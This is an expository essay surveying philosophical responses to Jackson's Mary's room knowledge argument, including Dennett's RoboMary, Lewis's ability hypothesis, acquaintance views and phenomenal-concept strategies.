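All of this could be true and Mary could still learn something. A person who has memorised a description of a stranger may recognise him immediately at a railway station, even though he has never seen the stranger's face before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the corresponding reply and cites a 1995 paper by Dale Jacquette that discusses the banana in detail. If Mary looks at a red patch and thinks "oh, so this is red", she acquires a concept of how red looks and can immediately use it to form many new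 beliefs, such as that roses look this way to other people. So her earlier knowledge was incomplete. Hardin's Mary immediately finds out both how the colours look and which of them other people see in the sky, whereas Nida-Rümelin's Marianna had to wait to find out the second.

The banana story therefore supports Dennett's view only if Mary saw through the trick because she already knew how blue and yellow look, but she could have seen through it without knowing that. Howard Robinson similarly objected that knowing how one would react to a colour is different from knowing what it is like to see it. Dennett answered that nobody had yet explained the difference. If there is no difference, a Mary who could predict all her reactions would have nothing left to learn, but the banana story doesn't give us a reason to believe that.

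### RoboMary

Because it is hard to say how a human being could use knowledge of her own brain to find out how red looks, Dennett replaced Mary with a robot, RoboMary. She is a standard Mark 19, a model that normally has colour vision, except that her cameras are black-and-white. While she waits for colour cameras, she learns everything about how Mark 19s see colour. She can bring coloured objects into her cell, let other Mark 19s look at them, and compare their internal responses with her own. She also learns the code that all Mark 19s use to register colours, which assigns a number to each of a million shades.

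In the first version, Dennett lets RoboMary change the numbers in her own colour registers. She writes software that looks up the usual colour of whatever is in front of her and inserts the right number in each pixel, much as television companies have colourised old films. When she looks at a ripe banana, she "sees it as yellow". She compares her registers with those of other Mark 19s looking at the same objects, and corrects any errors. When the colour cameras arrive, she turns off the software, opens her eyes and notices so little change that she has to check that the new cameras are there.

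Some readers will object to Dennett's RoboMary story on the grounds that robots have no colour experiences. Dennett replied that on his kind of physicalism people are robots too, "made of robots made of robots", so anyone who dismisses the story for this reason is assuming that physicalism is false. His reply seems fair, and a critic can grant that RoboMary has experiences for the sake of argument.

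A better objection is that RoboMary had already seen yellow before the cameras arrived. Mary could do much the same by rubbing her closed eyes until coloured patches appeared. Dennett foresaw this objection and said that RoboMary was only using her imagination, as Mary is free to do. He then supposed that Mary, after hours of trying, stumbles on the look of red in a daydream, checks it against everything she knows, and later picks out the red circle from three coloured ones. We might conclude that she figured out how red looks without seeing it, so Jackson was wrong. Or we might say that imagining red is already a way of experiencing it, so her success supports him. Dennett thought this second answer would make the debate trivial, because nothing would count as knowing what red is like unless it also counted as experiencing red.

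But the debate is about the nontrivial question of whether the physical facts are enough for Mary to know how red looks. Kiymaz (2021) distinguishes the claim that she can't deduce what seeing red is like from the claim that she can't accurately imagine it on the basis of physical knowledge. If she imagined it accurately, she would know what it is like, even if she could not have deduced it. This gives some force to Jackson's remark that her powers of imagination are beside the point. The remark is a better reply to the daydream than it was to Churchland, because the daydreaming Mary finds the image by luck and then has to observe her own reactions to check that it is red.

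### The locked robot

In Dennett's second version, RoboMary can no longer give herself colour experiences. Her designers have locked her colour registers to shades of grey, and she can't break the lock, so she can't see or imagine red. She uses some spare memory to build a complete model of herself, working from the outside as she would with any other robot, and leaves the model's colour system unlocked.

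RoboMary then looks at a ripe tomato, which appears grey to her, and records everything this sets off in her. Dennett calls her total response state A. The model responds as she would have if her colour system had not been locked, and ends up in state B. RoboMary notes every difference between the two states and adjusts herself until she is in state B. This is the condition in which an experience of red would have left her, not an experience of red itself, or even an imagined one. Dennett concludes that she now knows what it is like to see a red tomato, and that nothing will surprise her when somebody unlocks her colour system and gives her colour cameras.

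To show that this condition doesn't require an earlier experience, he also described Swamp Mary. Just before her release, a bolt of lightning happens to rearrange her brain into the state that seeing a red rose would have left it in. When she sees a rose a few seconds later, she reacts as if she had seen plenty of them. RoboMary reaches the same state through her own hard work.

These stories give good reason to think that someone could know what red is like without ever having seen it. That is compatible with the knowledge argument, which, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy formulates it, requires only that Mary could not start from the complete physical truth and deduce by reason alone what she learns. Just before RoboMary adjusts herself, she has finished her model and has the full list of differences between state A and state B. If she already knows how red looks, she has no need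 to adjust anything. If she doesn't, her complete physical knowledge was not enough, and she found out by changing herself. Dennett himself explains her success by saying that "she has managed to put herself into just such a dispositional state".

This is the most damaging reply to Dennett. An engineer who understood bicycles and brains perfectly might rewire her own brain so that she could ride well, but that wouldn't mean she could ride before the rewiring. Swamp Mary makes the problem plainer, because lightning puts her brain into the right state without any reasoning on her part. Pointing out that RoboMary used only physical information doesn't help much. In 1982 Jackson believed that brain states cause qualia, so he too would have expected a person who put her brain into the right state to have the experience that goes with it. A dualist of his kind would therefore predict the same result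 as Dennett for the first version of RoboMary.

Dennett could still say that RoboMary knew how red looks before she adjusted herself, and that the change only made her react differently. To say this, he needs functionalism or something close to it. Functionalism is the view that a mental state consists in its causes and effects. In *What RoboDennett Still Doesn't Know*, Beaton (2005) argues that the flaw in Dennett's reasoning concerns the core of functionalism and depends on whether Dennett is right that there is "no fact of the matter" about what subjective experience consists in.

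George Graham and Terry Horgan had made a similar point in 2000, though they opposed the view that Mary would learn nothing. They imagined Mary's daughter, Mary Mary, who accepts Michael Tye's theory that the felt character of an experience is a kind of content that is ready to affect beliefs and desires. They argued that if the theory is true, she already understands everything about colour experience and has no reason to expect a surprise. But "surely", they said, she would be surprised and delighted, so something must be wrong with the theory. Dennett accepted their reasoning up to the word "surely", but said they still had to show that she would find the "greater richness" they expected.

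Dennett was entitled to ask for an argument, but he needed one as well, because he meant the 4,765 steps as a joke and nobody has supplied even the first. Paul Churchland, his closest ally here, conceded that no sentence of the form "x is a sensation of red" follows from premises in the language of neuroscience. He did not think this mattered, because he considered deduction too strict a requirement for any scientific reduction. Patricia Churchland treated the question as empirical. A lecture handout from MIT OpenCourseWare (2019) quotes her prediction that completed neuroscience will resemble ours about as much as modern physics resembles Aristotle's. If she is right, it is too early to say whether Mary would learn something or, as Dennett claims, nothing.

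## The view that Mary gains an ability or acquaintance, not a fact

Physicalists who think Dennett went too far can agree with Jackson that Mary learns something and deny only that what she learns is a fact. Textbooks usually distinguish three kinds of knowledge: knowing that something is so, knowing how to do something, and knowing a person, place or thing. Someone can read a complete book on swimming and still not know how to swim. A tourist who has memorised a guidebook may know more truths about Rome than a resident does, yet not know Rome. If Mary's new knowledge is one of the last two kinds, seeing red can surprise her even though her science left out no fact.

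### The ability hypothesis

In 1980 Laurence Nemirow, reviewing a book by Nagel, suggested that understanding an experience means being able to recreate it in imagination, and that this doesn't require grasping any special facts. Lewis (1983), in *Postscript to "Mad Pain and Martian Pain"*, took up the idea and illustrated it with Vegemite, the Australian yeast spread. Someone who has never tasted Vegemite doesn't know what it is like, and lessons in chemistry and physiology won't teach her. After one taste, she can recognise the flavour again, imagine it at will, and predict whether she would want a second helping of Vegemite ice cream. Lewis held that knowing what the taste is like consists of having such abilities and involves no further knowledge.

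Lewis later settled on the abilities to remember, imagine and recognise an experience, each of which needs qualifying. Cath (2024), in *Knowing what it is like and the three "Rs"*, describes Eric, an American who imagines Vegemite as a sweet spread tasting of liquorice because his Australian friends gave him false information. Eric can imagine eating Vegemite, but not accurately, so Lewis must have meant the ability to imagine an experience accurately. Remembering has to involve bringing the taste back to mind, since people who have never tried Vegemite can remember being told that it is salty and a bit like soy sauce. Someone can recognise a smell in a friend's kitchen a moment before realising that it is nutmeg, so recognising an experience doesn't require being able to name it.

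Lewis compared us to a machine with two parts. One part is a data bank that stores information, reasons with it and answers questions. The other makes a template of any pattern it is shown and uses the template to recognise that pattern later. There is no reason to expect such a machine to make templates from descriptions, so it could store a full description of a pattern and still be unable to recognise it. When first shown the pattern, it would gain an ability but no information. The example shows how a wholly physical thing could be in something like Mary's position, but not that we are built that way. Jackson could also reply that the machine has no experiences for its data bank to leave out.

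### Lewis's argument

In *What Experience Teaches*, Lewis (1988) developed the view from a talk he gave in Melbourne in July 1981. He contrasted it with a rival he called the hypothesis of phenomenal information. By "information" he meant whatever rules out possibilities. If you learn that a meeting is on Monday, you can stop allowing for Tuesday. On the rival hypothesis, tasting Vegemite works the same way. Before you try it, there are several ways it might taste, and you can't learn from any lesson which is right. The first mouthful rules out all the others.

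Physicalists can't accept this. If Mary knows everything physical and still can't rule out either of two possibilities about how red looks to other people, the two must differ in some non-physical respect. Lewis said that granting this "would be defeat". But so far this only gives physicalists a motive to want a different account. It gives people who are undecided about physicalism no reason to accept one.

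Lewis's argument about lessons applies to dualists as well as physicalists. He imagined a finished science of non-physical things, which he called parapsychology, and let Mary study that in black and white too. It seems just as clear that she would not know what it is like to see red. The information she lacks would therefore have to be independent of anything a lesson on any subject could contain, and not merely non-physical. Lewis thought this much stranger than ordinary dualism, because someone who discovered how souls work could presumably write it down.

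This resembles Churchland's objection about ectoplasm, and a dualist can answer it as Jackson answered Churchland, by denying that lectures could teach the whole truth about qualia. That position is consistent, but it commits the dualist to facts that no teacher could convey to a pupil who hadn't had the right experience. On Lewis's account, the failure of lessons is not odd. Nobody expects a lecture to make them able to swim, or infers from this that swimming involves a special class of facts. Lewis concluded that abilities explain everything phenomenal information would explain, without the extra facts.

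The argument for the ability hypothesis, as summarized in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, has two doubtful premises. The first is that phenomenal information is the *only* alternative to the ability hypothesis. There are at least two others, acquaintance and the view that Mary comes to know an old fact in a new way. The second doubtful premise, which most of the objections concern, is that abilities explain all the data.

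### What Mary worries about

Jackson later agreed with Lewis, but in 1986 he argued that Mary must gain more than abilities. He supposed that she had heard a lecture on scepticism about other minds while she was in the room. When she sees her first tomato, she thinks that she now knows more about what other people experience. Then she remembers the lecture and wonders whether she is generalising wildly from a single case. In the end she decides that she does know. Her abilities stay the same, since she can imagine red just as well when she is doubtful as when she is confident. Jackson argued that her doubt must therefore have been about whether she had gained factual knowledge of other people.

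This is a good objection to the claim that Mary gains only abilities, because her worry is about something that is either true or false. It is a weaker defence of the knowledge argument, because people can be unsure about questions that have only one possible answer. A student may be unsure whether 391 is a prime number, although arithmetic settles that it isn't. If physicalism is true, the facts about other people's brains settle how tomatoes look to them, and Mary may be in the student's position. Lewis could then say that she lacks no information in his sense, but he would have to admit that, besides any abilities, she now has a thought that can be right or wrong.

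Brian Loar made a related point about grammar, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. After her release, Mary can reason that if seeing red is like *this*, then it is not like *that*. Only something true or false can follow "if", so know-how can't. For example, "if how to swim, then ..." makes no sense.

Janet Levin observed that someone who sees an unfamiliar colour seems to learn facts about it, such as which other colours it resembles. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Michael Tye replied that ability theorists such as Lewis and Nemirow need not deny this, as long as they hold that those facts were also available in some other way. This reply works for resemblances between colours, which Mary could have looked up, but less well for the thought that seeing red is like *this*, since it is hard to say how she could have learned that in the room.

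### Knowledge without the ability

If knowing what red is like is the same as having certain abilities, nobody can have one without the other. In 1994, the philosopher Earl Conee tried to show that a person could have either one alone.

In one of Conee's cases, Mary has no visual imagination and is staring at a ripe tomato. Conee thought it evident that she then knows what it is like to see red, even though she can't imagine it. Cath (2024), in *Knowing What It Is Like*, reports Nemirow's answer that a Mary who can't imagine colour may also lack the knowledge. Nemirow argues that when we say ordinary people looking at a tomato know what it is like, we assume that they could imagine it later. Cath replies that this is only what normally happens. Conee had agreed that the ability normally goes with the knowledge, and the dispute was over whether the knowledge requires the ability.

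People with aphantasia, who can't form good mental images, are a real counterpart of Conee's Mary. Cath points out that such a person may be unable to picture her mother's face but still recognise it, and will not be surprised by how it looks. It would be odd to say that she doesn't know what it is like to see her mother. This counts against Nemirow's version, which relies on imagination alone. Lewis also included recognition, and Conee seems to have assumed too quickly that a Mary who couldn't visualise red couldn't recognise it either. Cath suggests that none of the three abilities is necessary in every context, and that we say someone knows what an experience is like when she has enough of them for the purpose at hand.

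That loosened version can account for aphantasia, but not for a Mary who would lose all three abilities the moment she looked away, if we still think she knows what red is like while she looks. An ability theorist has to say that this Mary has the experience without the knowledge, and that we are inclined to say otherwise because the two usually occur together. I doubt anyone's judgement about such a strange case is firm enough to decide the matter.

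### The ability without the knowledge

Conee's other character, Martha, is very good at visualising shades between those she has seen. She has seen burgundy red and fire red but never cherry red, and somebody tells her that cherry red is midway between them. She can then imagine it, but Conee argued that until she does, she doesn't know what it is like to see cherry red. This seems right, since someone who can do long division doesn't already know the answer to every sum she could work out.

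A defender of Lewis could reply that the ability must be direct, so that Martha must be able to call up cherry red without constructing it from its neighbours. She can do this once she has visualised the shade, so the hypothesis fits her case again. But the obvious explanation of why a single attempt gives her this ability is that it shows her what cherry red is like. Gertler argued more generally in 1999, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, that we can recognise experiences of red by how they feel because we know what seeing red is like. The ability does not explain the knowledge, as it should if the two were the same.

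Amy Kind argued in 2019 that Mary could already imagine seeing red while she was in the room, so she can't gain that ability by leaving. The natural reply is that she could imagine it only in the way Eric imagines Vegemite, and that she gains the ability to imagine it *correctly*. Kind thinks this version has problems too. One difficulty is that Mary might, by luck, picture exactly the right colour, as in Dennett's daydream, but take it for green. To exclude this, an ability theorist would have to add that she knows which colour she is picturing, and that looks like knowledge of a fact.

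### Is knowing how a kind of knowing that?

Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson also challenged the hypothesis in 2001, arguing that knowing how to do something is itself knowledge of a truth. On their view, knowing how to ride a bicycle means knowing, of some way of riding, that it is a way for you to ride, and knowing this in a practical way, not merely from a diagram. If they are right, Mary can't gain know-how without gaining knowledge of a truth, and the contrast Lewis relied on between know-how and factual knowledge disappears.

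Lewis might have answered that Mary knew how to imagine red all along but was unable to do it. Sassarini (2025), in *Is the Knowledge Argument a Frege Puzzle?*, explains why Stanley and Williamson rejected this. A pianist who loses her arms may still know how to play, but the loss of her arms explains why she can't. Nothing comparable stops Mary, so the best explanation of why she can't imagine red is that she doesn't know how.

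Yuri Cath's 2009 reply accepts their account of know-how but denies that it helps Jackson. Sassarini applies the reply to Mary. Mary knows from neuroscience exactly what state the brain is in when someone imagines red (the P-state). While still in the room, she knows from her textbooks that being in the P-state is a way to imagine red. She gains new knowledge after her release because she comes to know this same truth in a practical manner, and so can imagine red. This answers the objection to Lewis's view, but makes his view look much more like its physicalist rival, on which Mary comes to know an old fact in a new way.

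In *What the Ability Hypothesis Is Not*, Schwarz thinks that almost everybody has misread Lewis as denying that knowing what it is like involves any knowledge-that. On Schwarz's reading, Lewis denied that it involves *information*, in Lewis's own sense of the word. Stanley and Williamson could then be right about know-how without refuting Lewis, provided that Mary's new knowledge doesn't rule out any possibility she previously had to leave open. Cath describes another possible reply, which is to stop talking about know-how and identify Mary's new knowledge directly with her abilities.

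### Acquaintance

Conee rejected the ability hypothesis but agreed with Lewis that Mary learns no new fact. He held that she instead becomes acquainted with a property. For Conee, being acquainted with something means being familiar with it in the most direct way possible, which for a quality means experiencing it. Mary need only see red and notice the experience to become acquainted with the property.

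Conee's physicalist holds that the felt quality of red is a physical property of experiences, and that Mary already knew every truth about it. She knew which experiences have it and what causes them. She could even have thought "red things look *that* way" while pointing to someone else looking attentively at something red. When she leaves the room, she becomes acquainted with the property itself. This account also gives the verdicts Conee wanted on his two cases. The Mary who can't visualise is acquainted with red while she looks at it, and Martha is not acquainted with cherry red until she pictures it.

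The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that "acquaintance" sometimes means a kind of knowledge and sometimes just having an experience. If Conee means only that Mary has a new experience, everyone, including Jackson, agrees with him, and he hasn't explained what she learns. If he means a kind of knowledge, he has to show that it contains no knowledge of facts.

Gertler objects that physicalists can't explain why having an experience is the most direct way to know its quality. Physical properties don't usually work this way. Having type O blood, for example, doesn't give anyone a better grasp of blood types than a laboratory test would. A dualist can say that felt qualities are, by their nature, revealed to whoever has them. A physicalist can borrow from Lewis's machine and say that the brain registers its own states by a different route from learning through textbooks. That explains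 why the route is different, but it is less clear that it explains why the route seems so much more revealing.

Alter objects that even if Conee is right about what acquaintance is, it makes new factual knowledge possible. Once Mary is acquainted with the quality, she can know that other people's experiences have it, in a sense she could not before. Cath agrees, and points out that Mary might well say she used to wonder how red would look and has now found out. People wonder about questions, and the answer to a question is a truth. Cath also follows Tye in finding it intuitive that Mary's state of knowledge when she attends to her own experience is very different from the one she had in the room when she pointed to somebody else's.

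*Mary and Propositional Knowledge*, the main recent defence of Conee's side, introduces Chromophobe Mary. She has grown afraid of colours, so before leaving the room she makes lenses that keep her vision black and white and display the name of each colour as text. For years she walks about outside, correctly calling things red or turquoise. Then she stands in front of a wall she knows is red and takes the lenses off. Unlike Nida-Rümelin's Marianna, she has no labels left to match to colours. The paper challenges anyone who thinks she learns a truth at that moment to say what it is.

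The obvious candidate for a truth Mary learns is that red looks like *this*. The paper answers that if nobody can grasp this truth without the experience, public language can't express it, and we should be reluctant to believe in such truths. It also questions the appeal to ordinary speech. "My dog knows who I am thinking of" most naturally means that the dog knows the person, not that it knows the answer to a question, and "Mary knows what it is like to see red" could work the same way. Sassarini in effect replies that other languages count against this reading, since German and Italian have separate verbs for knowing a truth and knowing a thing, and speakers naturally use the first for knowing what something is like.

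Neither side can settle the matter by grammar, but Mary's remark about wondering seems to favour Cath. Mary now knows the very thing she used to wonder, and the verb "wonder" can't take a colour as its object. The worry about private truths is more serious, though it will not persuade a dualist who already believes there are facts no lecture could convey.

Tye has held several of these positions, and his changes of mind show how hard it is to explain what Mary gains without saying that she learns a fact. In 2000 he proposed that a person knows what an experience is like if she either has Lewis's abilities or is having the experience and knows by introspection that it is like this. In 2009 he turned to acquaintance, but he still described Mary's discovery as involving "a mixture of factual and objectual knowledge", where objectual knowledge is knowledge of a thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia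 of Philosophy therefore lists him as a defender of the acquaintance view, while *Mary and Propositional Knowledge* quotes the same passage as an example of the view that she gains knowledge of a truth. By 2019 he and Alex Grzankowski were arguing that how we are acquainted with a thing helps determine which beliefs we have about it, so Mary's new acquaintance brings new factual knowledge.

The two views can be combined. Conee allowed that abilities might matter once an experience is over, and Cath defends a version of this. While Mary is looking at the tomato, she may know what red is like by being aware of her experience. This awareness can't explain how she still knows a week later in the dark, and Lewis's abilities are the natural explanation for that. This seems the most useful part of the ability hypothesis to keep, though Cath says the hypothesis has few proponents today. He does not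 think it answers Jackson, because he thinks Mary also learns the answer to a question.

Some philosophers are still trying to revive Lewis's view as a defence of physicalism. *Neo-Lewisian perspectives on consciousness and information* replaces the abilities Lewis listed with abilities to direct attention in new ways, but grants that Mary gains new information when she learns what it is like to see colours. Lewis had appealed to abilities so that he could deny this. A physicalist who accepts the revision has to explain how Mary can gain new information that isn't about anything her physics left out.

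## The view that Mary learns an old fact in a new way

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that most physicalist philosophers accept some version of what it calls the New Knowledge/Old Fact View. They agree that Mary learns a new truth, which Lewis and Conee denied, but say that it isn't about a new fact. On this view, the fact that makes her new belief true had already made one of her old scientific beliefs true, so her discovery doesn't show that physics has left anything out.

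### One fact and two thoughts

The morning star and the evening star are both the planet Venus. Someone who didn't know this could be sure that the morning star is a planet and still believe that the evening star is not. If she then found out that the evening star is a planet, she would have learned something. But her new belief is true because Venus is a planet, and she already knew that under another name.

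John knows that John is in Amsterdam but has forgotten that he is John. His is a purer case of learning an old fact in a new way than the stargazer's. The stargazer discovers something further about Venus, that it appears in both the evening and the morning sky, whereas John can realise where he is without discovering anything further about where people are. Physicalists would like Mary's case to be like John's, and much of the dispute is about whether it is more like the stargazer's.

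In her room, Mary can think about the experience of seeing red only in scientific terms, perhaps as a certain pattern of activity in the visual cortex. After seeing a tomato, she can also think of it as *this* experience, while attending to how red looks to her. Her new concept is a phenomenal concept, which is a concept of a felt quality. On most accounts, a person can have such a concept only if she has had the experience. If physicalism is true, her two concepts apply to the same property of the brain. Her new thought that tomatoes give other people *this* experience is then true because of a fact she already knew in neuroscientific terms.

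Physicalists add that the two concepts are independent, so someone who has both cannot tell by reasoning alone that they apply to the same thing. For physicalists, this also explains why dualism is tempting. *The Phenomenal Concept Strategy* says that however much physical information we receive, we can always intelligibly think that it might all be true and *this* feeling be absent. We therefore seem to be imagining a world physically like ours but without what Mary discovered. On the old-fact view, such a world is impossible, and it seems possible only because we have two unconnected ways of thinking about the same thing.

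### Gaining a concept and gaining a belief

Nida-Rümelin's Marianna, who wonders which of her four coloured slides matches the sky, already has phenomenal concepts, which she gained by seeing colours. Before that, she could not have wondered which slide matches. If her friends told her years ago that the sky looks blue to people, she can believe this in one sense and still believe, in another sense, that it looks to them the way the red slide looks to her. Nida-Rümelin calls the second belief a phenomenal belief because it uses a phenomenal concept. Marianna corrects it when she goes outside and sees the sky.

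Marianna's case makes the physicalist's task harder. Mary can't know that tomatoes cause *this* experience if she can't yet think about *this* experience at all. Byrne's monkey, who had no idea what a symmetry group is, was ignorant for the same sort of reason. But Marianna, like Stoljar's Experienced Mary, already has the concept, so a missing concept can't explain why even complete physical knowledge would not seem to give her the answer. Physicalists have to say that phenomenal concepts are so unlike scientific ones that nobody can reason from one kind to the other, even if they have both. They therefore need an account of what phenomenal concepts are, and they don't agree on one.

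### Perry's demonstratives

John Perry's account, published in 2001, starts from the fact that a complete calendar doesn't tell you that today is Sunday, and a complete map doesn't tell you where you are. Knowing these things requires words such as "today", "here" and "I", whose reference depends on who uses them and when. Perry held that Mary's new thought is of the same kind. When she sees the sky and thinks "so having blue experiences is like *this*", the word "this" refers to a physical property of her present experience. She already knew about that property, but she could not have referred to it in this way before.

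The account that compares Mary's new knowledge to knowledge expressed with words like "I" and "today" is the least mysterious, since nobody thinks such words threaten physicalism, but it probably explains too little. In *Phenomenal Concepts and the Explanatory Gap*, Chalmers (2006) observes that this kind of ignorance disappears when viewed from outside. Chalmers could know every objective fact and still not know that he is David Chalmers, but nobody else who knew all those facts could be ignorant of it in the same way. Mary's case is different, because a second scientist in her own black-and-white room could know every physical fact about Mary and still not know what it is like for Mary to see a tomato. A physicalist may reply that the second scientist lacks a concept, but then that concept is not much like "I" or "today", which she has.

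Chalmers also points out that when Mary attends to her experience, she can learn that *this* state has a particular felt quality. That is a substantial discovery, unlike the trivial truth that "this state is this state". So she must be thinking of the quality in some way other than just pointing at it.

Robert Stalnaker objected in 2008 that Perry had explained the wrong step. He argued that finding your place on a map is like Marianna's discovery of which slide matches the sky, but the puzzling step comes earlier, when she first learns what the colours are like. For his own comparison, he used a bomb disposal expert who points at the ground and says a bomb is buried *there* and will explode within five minutes unless they defuse it *now*. He thought someone who was absent could not know what the expert knew, even with the exact coordinates and the time of the explosion. Stoljar answered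 that an absent person could not even entertain the expert's thought, while Mary in her room can wonder whether what she later learns is true.

### Loar's recognitional concepts

*What is a Phenomenal Concept?* names Horgan among the first to propose the old-fact view and credits Brian Loar with perhaps the most detailed version. Loar's phenomenal concepts are recognitional. A desert walker who knows no botany may learn to recognise a kind of cactus and think "there's another of *those*". A botanist can think about the same kind by its place in a classification. Neither can tell by reflection that they are thinking of the same kind, but nobody concludes from this that there are two kinds.

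The walker recognises the cactus by how it looks, so a further property, its appearance, connects her concept with the plant. Loar held that phenomenal concepts need no such intermediate property. On his view, the felt quality of red triggers the concept directly, and that quality is a property of the brain.

Direct recognition may not be enough, though. Katalin Balog imagined "Yogis", people who can directly recognise some of their own brain states even though those states have no felt quality, to show that such recognition requires nothing non-physical. Chalmers replied that a Yogi who entered a new state for the first time would learn only that *that* sort of state is *that* sort of state, and Mary learns more than this. His objection is fair against any account that equates knowing what a state is like with being able to pick it out. Error is also a problem. Papineau notes in *Phenomenal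 and Perceptual Concepts* that if a recognitional concept applies to whatever its owner would recognise as falling under it, she can never misapply it.

### Papineau's and Balog's quotational concepts

Perry and Loar say little about why thinking of a pain should seem to bring the pain itself to mind. David Papineau tried to explain this in a 2002 book by comparing phenomenal concepts to quotation marks. To mention the word "zymurgy", a writer puts the word itself between the marks. Papineau suggested that we similarly think about an experience with a thought of the form "the experience: ...", in which the experience, or an imagined copy of it, fills the gap. Mary could not think about seeing red this way in her room because she had neither the experience nor a copy of it to fill the gap.

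Tim Crane and others found a problem with the quotational account. Mary ought to be able to think truly, "I am not now having or imagining *that* experience". But on this account, the thought would contain the experience or a copy of it, so it would be false whenever she thought it.

Papineau later revised the account, replacing quotation with what he calls sensory templates. When you see an unfamiliar bird in the garden, your visual system stores a template that lets you recognise the bird later, picture it, and collect information about it. You can use the same template to think about this one bird, its species, or the experience of seeing it. Which of these you are thinking about depends on the kind of information you carry over to the next occasion. If you expect a missing claw next time, you are thinking about the individual, and if you expect it to eat seeds, you may be thinking about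 the species. If you expect the thing to stop when you close your eyes and go fuzzy when you are tired, you are thinking about your experience.

On this version, Mary lacks the concept because human beings are born with few or no templates, and she doesn't acquire one for red until she sees something red. Papineau treats this as an accident of human biology, since a creature born with the template could know what red is like without having seen it. In reply to Crane, he argues that once Mary has the template, she can open a separate mental file for what she learns about the experience. She can use that file without experiencing or imagining red, so her thought that she isn't having the experience can be true.

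Balog's *In Defense of the Phenomenal Concept Strategy* (2012) keeps more of the original idea. When a person applies a phenomenal concept to her present experience, the experience is literally part of the concept, and this is why the concept refers to the experience's felt quality. Most concepts don't work this way. The concept of water, for example, could be made of anything in the brain, as long as it had the right connections with water. Balog thinks this explains why we seem to grasp our experiences directly rather than through a description. Joseph Levine objects that physical presence can't explain presence to the mind. Brains also contain iron, and nobody is aware of iron merely by having a thought with some iron in it. Balog has to answer that an experience, unlike iron, already has a felt quality. A physicalist may say this, but the account of concepts then depends on physicalism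 about experience being true, so it can't do much to support it.

### Whether Mary already has the concept

Stoljar's remark that Mary could wonder about these things in her room suggests a doubt about all three accounts. If she can wonder whether red is like *that*, perhaps she already has the concept. Derek Ball and Michael Tye both argued in 2009 that she does. They relied on social externalism, the view that what our concepts are about depends partly on the people we talk to. In Tyler Burge's standard example, a man tells his doctor that he has arthritis in his thigh. Arthritis occurs only in joints, so he is wrong, but he has to have the concept of arthritis to be wrong about it. He has it because he uses the word in a community that includes experts. Mary has spent years reading and hearing about red experiences, and could acquire her concept from people who have had them.

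Ball argued that this is a problem for both physicalists and the knowledge argument. If Mary needs no new concept, physicalists can't use one to explain what she gains. He thought the knowledge argument also relies on concepts that only experience can supply.

Alter replied in 2013 that having a concept on loan from other people differs from mastering it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that Mary makes progress because she comes to master concepts she had only borrowed, and that mastering them may well require the experience. Physicalists can give the same reply, but Burge's patient gets a better grasp of arthritis by learning a fact about it. If Mary masters her concept by learning a fact about red experiences, Jackson's original question returns. So the physicalist has to say that having the experience is enough for mastery, without any further discovery about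 what the experience is.

### The return of a second property

The stargazer thinks of Venus in two ways because Venus has two properties, being visible in the morning and in the evening. Several philosophers, including Michael Lockwood and Stephen White, have argued that the same must hold for Mary. Her scientific concept picks out a brain state by its pattern of activity. If her phenomenal concept picks out that state by how it feels, then the feeling is a second property of the state. If that property isn't physical, physicalism is false. If it is physical, Mary already knew about it under some scientific description, and physicalists must again explain why she didn't know it by its feel.

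Loar designed his account to block this argument. If a phenomenal concept refers directly, there is no second property by which it picks out the brain state. Ned Block defended a similar position by distinguishing a way of thinking, which belongs to the thinker, from a property by which she identifies the thing she thinks about. Mary could then have two ways of thinking about a brain state without the state having two matching properties. This blocks the argument as stated, but Polcyn, in *Brian Loar on Physicalism and Phenomenal Concepts*, objects that Loar never explains why two concepts that each refer directly should refer to the same thing.

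A related argument concerns what Mary's new concept reveals. We could fail to know that water is H2O because we identified water by its surface features, which some other liquid might have turned out to have. But it is hard to make sense of discovering that what we call pain was something other than this feeling. Critics infer that the concept of pain must reveal what pain is, in which case we ought to be able to tell if pain were a brain state. In a version reported by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Philip Goff argues that if Mary's concept reveals the nature of red experiences, she learns their nature on her release. But if physicalism were true, she would already have known their complete nature.

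Papineau accepts that the concept of pain could not have referred to anything else, but he explains this by how the concept contains its referent. Similarly, a museum label with a chip of the mineral glued to it can't be about the wrong mineral, but the curator can still be ignorant of the mineral's chemistry. Balog concedes slightly more. She thinks a phenomenal concept reveals something essential about an experience, namely what it is like to have it, but not that the experience is physical. So the physicalist must deny that knowing how red looks means knowing everything about the nature of the experience. Many people feel that it does, but Mary's story doesn't show this, and anyone who uses the claim against physicalism has to argue for it.

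### Chalmers's dilemma

Chalmers also has an argument meant to defeat every account of this type, including any that nobody has thought of yet. Each account credits human beings with some special feature, such as recognitional concepts that work directly, or concepts that contain experiences. The physicalist then needs two things from it. The feature must explain why we are in Mary's position, unable to deduce what experiences are like from the physical facts, and physics must in turn explain why we have the feature. Chalmers argues that no feature can do both:

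1. If we can conceive of exact physical duplicates of ourselves who lack the feature, then physics does not explain why we have it.
2. If we cannot conceive of such duplicates, then the feature does not explain our situation.
3. Therefore, either physics does not explain the feature, or the feature does not explain our situation.

Calling something conceivable here means, at a minimum, that reasoning alone does not rule it out. Chalmers assumes only that zombies are conceivable, which physicalists of this kind normally grant, and not that these duplicates are really possible.

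These physicalists already accept that physics does not make it intelligible why there is any experience, because we can conceive of the physics without experience. The first premise applies the same reasoning to the special concepts. If we can also conceive of the physics without them, physics leaves them equally unexplained.

The second premise concerns the case where zombies would have the feature too. When Zombie Mary leaves her black-and-white room and sees a tomato, she gains the ability to sort red things together, and perhaps a thought like "I am in *this* state now". Mary learns what it is like to see red, but seeing red isn't like anything for Zombie Mary, so she seems to have nothing of the sort to learn. If both have the feature but only Mary makes the discovery, the feature doesn't explain the discovery. Chalmers also imagines two zombies debating whether they are conscious in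 a sense that goes beyond how they function. Most of these physicalists would side with the one who says yes if the debate took place in our world, but Chalmers finds it plausible that in the zombies' world the one who says no is right.

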